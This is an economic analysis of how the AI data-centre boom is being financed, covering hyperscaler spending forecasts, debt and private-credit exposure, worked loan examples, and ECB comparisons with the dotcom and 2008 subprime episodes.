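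Spending forecasts rose steeply during the year. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business puts the big hyperscalers' capital spending at about $380 billion in 2025. In March, Allianz's *AI capex cycle* forecast about $575 billion for 2026. By August, Bank of America expected $833 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to Allianz Global Investors, one of the group's fund managers. The lists of companies differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a large increase. EconoTimes reports that S&P expects six companies, including SpaceX but not CoreWeave, to spend more than $7 trillion over 2025–30.

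Five of the companies had raised nearly $302 billion by 22 July, including share sales, which is much more than $156 billion. One reason is that a group total offsets one company's shortfall with another's surplus. If one company has $50 billion to spare and another is $50 billion short, the combined gap is zero, but the second company still has to raise $50 billion. Companies also borrow ahead of their spending and sell new bonds to repay old ones.

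### Where the money comes from

Borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026). AI-related debt now accounts for about 31 percent of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

Smaller companies often borrow from private credit funds, which negotiate loans directly with borrowers and usually keep them until repayment. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), estimated in January that these funds had lent over $200 billion to AI-related companies. It projected that the amount would reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The average loan was only $169 million, so most of these loans are far smaller than a hyperscaler's data-centre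 project.

A hyperscaler can lease a building that someone else pays to build, as Meta will at Hyperion. According to BIS researchers, the landlord is often a separate company, or vehicle, that borrows from private credit funds and other institutions and repays them from the rent. The hyperscaler's capital expenditure can leave out much of the landlord's spending, so the $156 billion gap understates how much the build-out needs from lenders.

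Companies can also sell shares, which they never have to repay. ECB staff expect US stock-market listings to raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025 (Colliander, 2026, *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*). SpaceX's listing was the largest to date, and Anthropic was due to begin trading in November.

Banks lend at almost every stage. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit vehicles and the utilities involved. Adding that to the other figures would count some money twice, because a bank may lend to a private credit fund, which lends to a developer, which leases the finished building to Microsoft.

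### What an extra half a percentage point costs

If the hyperscalers took on $500 billion of new debt and had to pay an extra 50 basis points on all of it, the additional interest would be $2.5 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of the $800 billion that Moody's expects the six companies to spend in 2026. Even an extra 200 basis points would cost only $10 billion a year.

Chip prices matter far more. Aldasoro and colleagues use a rule of thumb that equipment makes up three-quarters of the cost of a new data centre. If all $800 billion went on data centres, a 10 percent rise in equipment prices would add $60 billion. Chip costs rose by about 50 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Allianz, but the companies still raised their spending plans.

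The extra interest accumulates because the companies pay it every year until the bonds mature. If they borrowed $500 billion a year for five years, it would reach $12.5 billion a year, which is still small compared with their yearly cash flow of $644 billion.

A single data-centre project has a much smaller financial margin. For example, a developer might build a $10 billion data centre with $2 billion of its own money and an $8 billion loan, repaid over 15 years at 7 percent interest in equal yearly payments of $878 million. After running costs, the rent would bring in $1.1 billion a year, or 1.25 times the payments, which is the lowest ratio the lenders will accept.

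If the interest rate rises to 9 percent, the same rent supports a loan of only $7.1 billion, so the developer has to put in $2.9 billion, about 45 percent more. It might negotiate a higher rent or find another investor; otherwise it won't build. Higher rates would therefore slow construction mainly by reducing how much developers can borrow.

### Limits that would bind sooner

Oracle would reach S&P's downgrade threshold long before it became unable to afford its interest payments. At the peak debt ratio S&P forecasts, about 2 percent more debt would push it to that threshold. A company in that position can sell shares, as Oracle did in November, or build less.

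Bond funds' own rules also limit how much AI debt they can buy. Suppose a fund has 15 percent of its money in AI-related bonds and may hold no more than 20 percent. Each year a tenth of its bonds mature, and it reinvests 31 percent of that money in AI-related bonds, matching their share of the bonds companies are selling. The fund would reach its limit in the fourth year. After that, it could put only 20 percent of its reinvested money into AI-related bonds, about a third less than before.

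The hyperscalers have put off that problem by finding new buyers, especially in Europe. They had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding in August, and now account for almost 8 percent of investment-grade euro bonds maturing in more than ten years, according to Colliander. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told members of the European Parliament that heavy issuance had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs in both dollars and euros. But the effects on similar companies' bonds were small and temporary. So investors still have money to lend, but they want higher returns for lending more to the same few companies.

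Weaker borrowers depend on lenders who are already under some pressure. According to 樊, the Fed found that business development companies, a type of private credit fund, were still limiting investor withdrawals and that more money was leaving them than arriving. A fund that is losing investors has less to lend, whatever interest rate a borrower offers.

Shortages of chips and power may slow the build-out before weaker credit does. Moody's expects demand for AI computing to hold up in 2027 but thinks these shortages will make data centres slower and more expensive to build, 金融界 reports. Delays spread the borrowing over a longer period, but they also postpone the income that should repay it.

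### Who would run short first

The table lists borrowers from strongest to weakest. The order is a judgement based on the ratings, swap prices and headroom in earlier sections.

| Borrower | If lenders pulled back, it could | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft | Use cash, accept a slightly lower rating or build less | Microsoft has a tight limit for its AAA rating |
| Amazon, Meta | Do the same, with less room before a downgrade | Amazon's debt is nearing S&P's limit; Meta's commitments are growing fast |
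| Oracle | Sell more shares or ask customers to pay in advance | S&P rates it one notch above junk |
| CoreWeave and similar companies | Borrow against chips and customer contracts | They rely on lenders to keep growing |
| A data centre without a tenant | Find more money from its owners or stop building | It has no rent to repay a loan |

Borrowing is much more expensive for companies with weak credit, such as CoreWeave. In late November, insuring its debt against default for five years cost 1,314 basis points (13.14 percent) a year. If bond buyers demanded that much on top of a safe yield of 4.8 percent, CoreWeave would pay about $180 million a year in interest on each new $1 billion of debt, enough to make many projects lose money.

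Companies with weaker credit can often borrow more cheaply by pledging their chips as collateral. Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era* describes chips as much riskier collateral than property, aircraft or ships. Lenders who seize chips can't wait for the market to recover, as they could with an office block. They have to sell quickly, probably during the same slump that stopped the borrower from paying.

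A loan to a single-site project may be safer than a loan to CoreWeave if a leading hyperscaler has leased the whole data centre before completion and effectively can't leave without repaying the project's debt in full. In practice, the hyperscaler repays such a loan. Allianz Global Investors favours projects with these terms and treats a rise in financing for data centres without tenants as a warning sign.

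### How losses would reach banks, insurers and pension funds

Moody's expects most of the technology giants to cope with more debt and thinks more of the risk will move to the banks, private credit funds and other investors who finance data centres, 金融界 reports. BIS researchers call the off-balance-sheet arrangements "shadow borrowing" and identify three ways in which trouble could spread:

- A vehicle may need to replace a loan when lenders have become cautious. If it has a five-year loan and a 15-year lease, it must find new lenders at least twice.
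- Private credit funds may lend freely in good times and pull back together in bad ones.
- A hyperscaler may have to pay out on a guarantee it gave the vehicle's lenders.

Banks are exposed because they provide funding lines to the vehicles, so even a bank that has never lent to an AI company can end up with a claim on a half-empty data centre.

Private credit funds' direct exposure to AI looks manageable on average, but it is concentrated in a minority of funds. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI-related loans made up about 5 percent of the average fund's lending. If the fund lost 40 percent of that money, its loans would be worth 2 percent less. Only about a fifth of private credit funds lend to AI-related companies, so an average across all funds understates the losses at the ones that do.

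These lenders also charge AI-related companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 they charge other borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues contrast this with the companies' very high share prices, and suggest that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future profits. Share prices could also reflect a small chance of enormous profits, which lenders wouldn't share. Even so, it is odd that lenders see no more risk in a new industry than in an established one.

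The ECB tested a severe shock to private credit in May. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) describes the trigger as disappointing AI revenue and reports that pension funds would lose 5 to 6 percent of their assets and insurers about 4 percent. Banks would lose no more than 1.3 percent of their equity, which is less than 0.1 percent of assets for a bank with equity worth 7 percent of its assets.

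Most of the damage in that scenario came from other markets. FT中文网's *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* reports that direct losses at eurozone institutions were limited. Insurers and pension funds lost more as shares, junk bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies fell in value, so a pension fund could lose money even if it held no AI loans.

Lagarde also expects falling share prices to do more harm in the euro area than bad AI debts, because institutions there still hold little of the debt. But US technology and AI companies make up 16 to 26 percent of the shares held by euro area investors other than banks, according to Colliander. If those companies lost 40 percent of their value, the investors' share portfolios would fall by 6 to 10 percent.

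Investors who borrow to buy shares can lose money much faster than those who don't. In July, the hedge fund Situational Awareness came close to collapse when its leveraged AI bets failed, and its assets fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion. Funds in trouble have to sell whatever they can, which may include sound bonds.

US banks have more at stake, with nearly $1 trillion of exposure. Much of that should be safe, since it includes lending to utilities and the richest technology companies. Chicago Booth warns that losses could reach $140 billion and grow as lending for AI infrastructure expands.

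### Dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic

Much of the demand for these data centres comes from a few AI developers. OpenAI accounts for roughly half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted future revenue, or about $320 billion. Oracle's customers sign for up to five years, and spread evenly over five years, OpenAI's payments would average $64 billion a year. Even if OpenAI could spend 60 percent of its revenue on Oracle, it would need revenue of more than $100 billion a year. OpenAI's missed revenue goal was therefore bad news for Oracle's lenders too.

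Anthropic's promises are harder to estimate. The ECB's total includes them, but subtracting the Fed's total from it doesn't isolate them, because the two central banks used different methods. At least one contract, a computing deal with SpaceX, commits Anthropic to little because either side can end it with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find another customer.

Suppose an AI developer stops paying for computing at the $10 billion data centre in the earlier example. What happens to the landlord's $8 billion loan depends on who rents the building:

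- If the tenant is Microsoft, it loses a customer but still pays the rent, and the landlord keeps repaying the loan.
- If the tenant is Oracle, it also owes the rent, but losing OpenAI would badly weaken Oracle itself. The landlord's lenders depend on OpenAI even though they have no contract with it.
- If the tenant is a small cloud company with no other large customer, it probably can't pay. The landlord has to find a new tenant in a poor market.

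In the last case, if the new tenant pays 30 percent less, the landlord receives $770 million a year but owes its lenders $878 million. That rent would repay a loan of about $7 billion at 7 percent over 15 years. The landlord may lose its whole $2 billion, and the lenders lose about $1 billion, or 12 percent. If the rent falls by half, the lenders lose about 37 percent. Any months the building stands empty add to the losses.

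Circular financing makes it harder to know how much of the demand would survive weaker credit. If a chipmaker invests $5 billion in an AI developer, which uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $5 billion of sales even though nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. According to Lichtenberg, the ECB says such deals inflate expected revenue because a company's own financing creates part of the demand it reports. The ECB notes that Nvidia owns stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Alphabet and Amazon have recorded income from increases in the value of their Anthropic stakes.

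Suppliers in many industries help customers pay, as carmakers do with car loans. This works as long as the customers eventually earn enough from someone else. 樊 reports that, according to the Fed, chipmakers often guarantee the future value of chips that developers use as collateral. If AI demand collapsed, a chipmaker could lose its sales, see the value of its stakes fall and have to pay out on its guarantees at the same time.

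### The ECB's comparison with the dotcom and subprime booms

In November, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that AI financing remained opaque, and the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". The review also compares the rapid move into debt with the dotcom boom and the US subprime mortgage boom that ended in the 2008 financial crisis, though the ECB doesn't call AI a bubble.

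According to Lichtenberg, six ECB authors list these similarities with the years before 2008:

- Companies have obligations that work like debt but don't appear as debt.
- Some revenue comes back to the company that provided the money.
- Bond investors may not believe the credit ratings.
- Loans last longer than the assets they paid for.
- Leverage is building up outside the banks.

A company that buys chips with a 30-year bond may have to replace them five times or more before it repays the bond. That needn't be a problem if each set of chips earns enough to pay for the next. If the first set doesn't, the company still owes the original debt after the chips have lost their value. By contrast, AI-related private credit loans last 4.7 years on average, which suits chips but is much too short for a building.

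Lichtenberg compares the off-balance-sheet commitments with the investment vehicles that Citigroup kept off its books. In December 2007, the bank announced that it would take $49 billion of their assets onto its balance sheet to prevent downgrades and fire sales. In the ECB's downside case, AI earnings disappoint and the hyperscalers gradually recognise the full debt for the build-out, which worsens their leverage and ratings. This gradual change would be easier to survive than Citigroup's, which came during a panic, because a hyperscaler knows years ahead when most of its leases will start. Guarantees are the exception, because a company may have to pay them suddenly.

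The dotcom comparison relies more on share prices. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports the ECB's concern that a wave of large stock-market listings could signal exuberance late in a boom. The money raised through listings in 2026 is on course to pass the dotcom peak relative to the US economy, and past waves of listings have often coincided with market peaks.

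Investors also expect profits to grow very quickly. Lagarde cites analysts' forecasts that earnings per share at large US technology companies will grow by around 45 percent a year for the next three to five years. At that rate, earnings would triple in three years and rise more than sixfold in five. She says revenue could fall short because of cheaper open-source models or shortages of energy, chips or grid capacity. Cheaper models could benefit people who use AI while causing severe losses for lenders who financed more expensive ones.

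### What favours today's borrowers

The largest borrowers are much richer than the typical borrower in either earlier boom. If the six companies in Moody's forecast stopped all capital expenditure, a year of their cash flow would cover more than 80 percent of the $770 billion of adjusted debt that five of them owe. Their many signed contracts prevent them from stopping overnight, but they could cut future projects, whereas a subprime borrower who had lost a job had no comparable choice. City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* lists Oracle and Apple as the only hyperscalers with more long-term debt than cash and short-term investments, though a company can soon spend its cash.

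The Fed sees the hyperscalers' strong cash flow as a difference from the telecoms boom of the 1990s. It says this cash flow reduced their need to issue debt, at least until this year. Most hyperscalers' free cash flow turned negative in 2026, so the advantage is shrinking.

The size of the boom also seemed reassuring in January, when Aldasoro and colleagues put spending on data centres and chip factories at about 1 percent of US GDP in mid-2025. They found the boom was half as large as the rise in IT investment during the dotcom years. By November, the Fed thought the pace of investment might soon exceed that of the 1990s telecoms cycle. The January comparison now looks dated, although the two use different measures.

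Euro area banks are in good condition, with bad loans at a record low of 2.2 percent in September. That makes a banking crisis like the one in 2008 less likely, but it wouldn't prevent a recession. Aldasoro and colleagues found that growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended, with the largest slowdown after the dotcom boom. The US economy may depend more on AI spending now. Nangle reports that S&P linked half of the past year's US private-sector growth to AI.

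If the hyperscalers' credit weakened, they would probably protect themselves by building less. Chipmakers, developers and smaller cloud companies would then lose orders they had borrowed against. Lenders to those companies could take heavy losses even if the hyperscalers repaid their own bondholders in full.

### Allianz's more confident view in March

Six months before the study of hidden debt, Allianz was less worried about AI spending. In *AI capex cycle*, it judged the investment cycle "intact for now" and found moderate signs of a bubble. It expected the hyperscalers' market power and cash reserves to protect them from energy shocks and the conflict in the Middle East. It also expected the supply of data centres to double by 2030. But it noted that credit spreads were widening, and took this as a sign that investors were examining balance sheets more closely.

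Ludovic Subran and Alexander Hirt worked on both the March analysis and the September study. The two views are compatible, because spending can continue even if lenders earn too little for financing it. The March analysis already suggested that another 50 percent rise in chip costs could push companies towards leasing, with estimated savings of 20 to 30 percent. But leasing also adds to the commitments that lowered credit quality in the September study.

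In August, Allianz Global Investors still saw no significant deterioration in the largest hyperscalers' credit. It was most confident about data-centre demand through 2027 and much less sure how AI would make money in the long run. An investor whose loan depends on a 15-year lease is exposed to that risk well beyond 2027. The firm said it would worry if hyperscalers reduced their commitment to future AI spending, but Moody's latest forecast is that they will spend at least 25 percent more in 2027.
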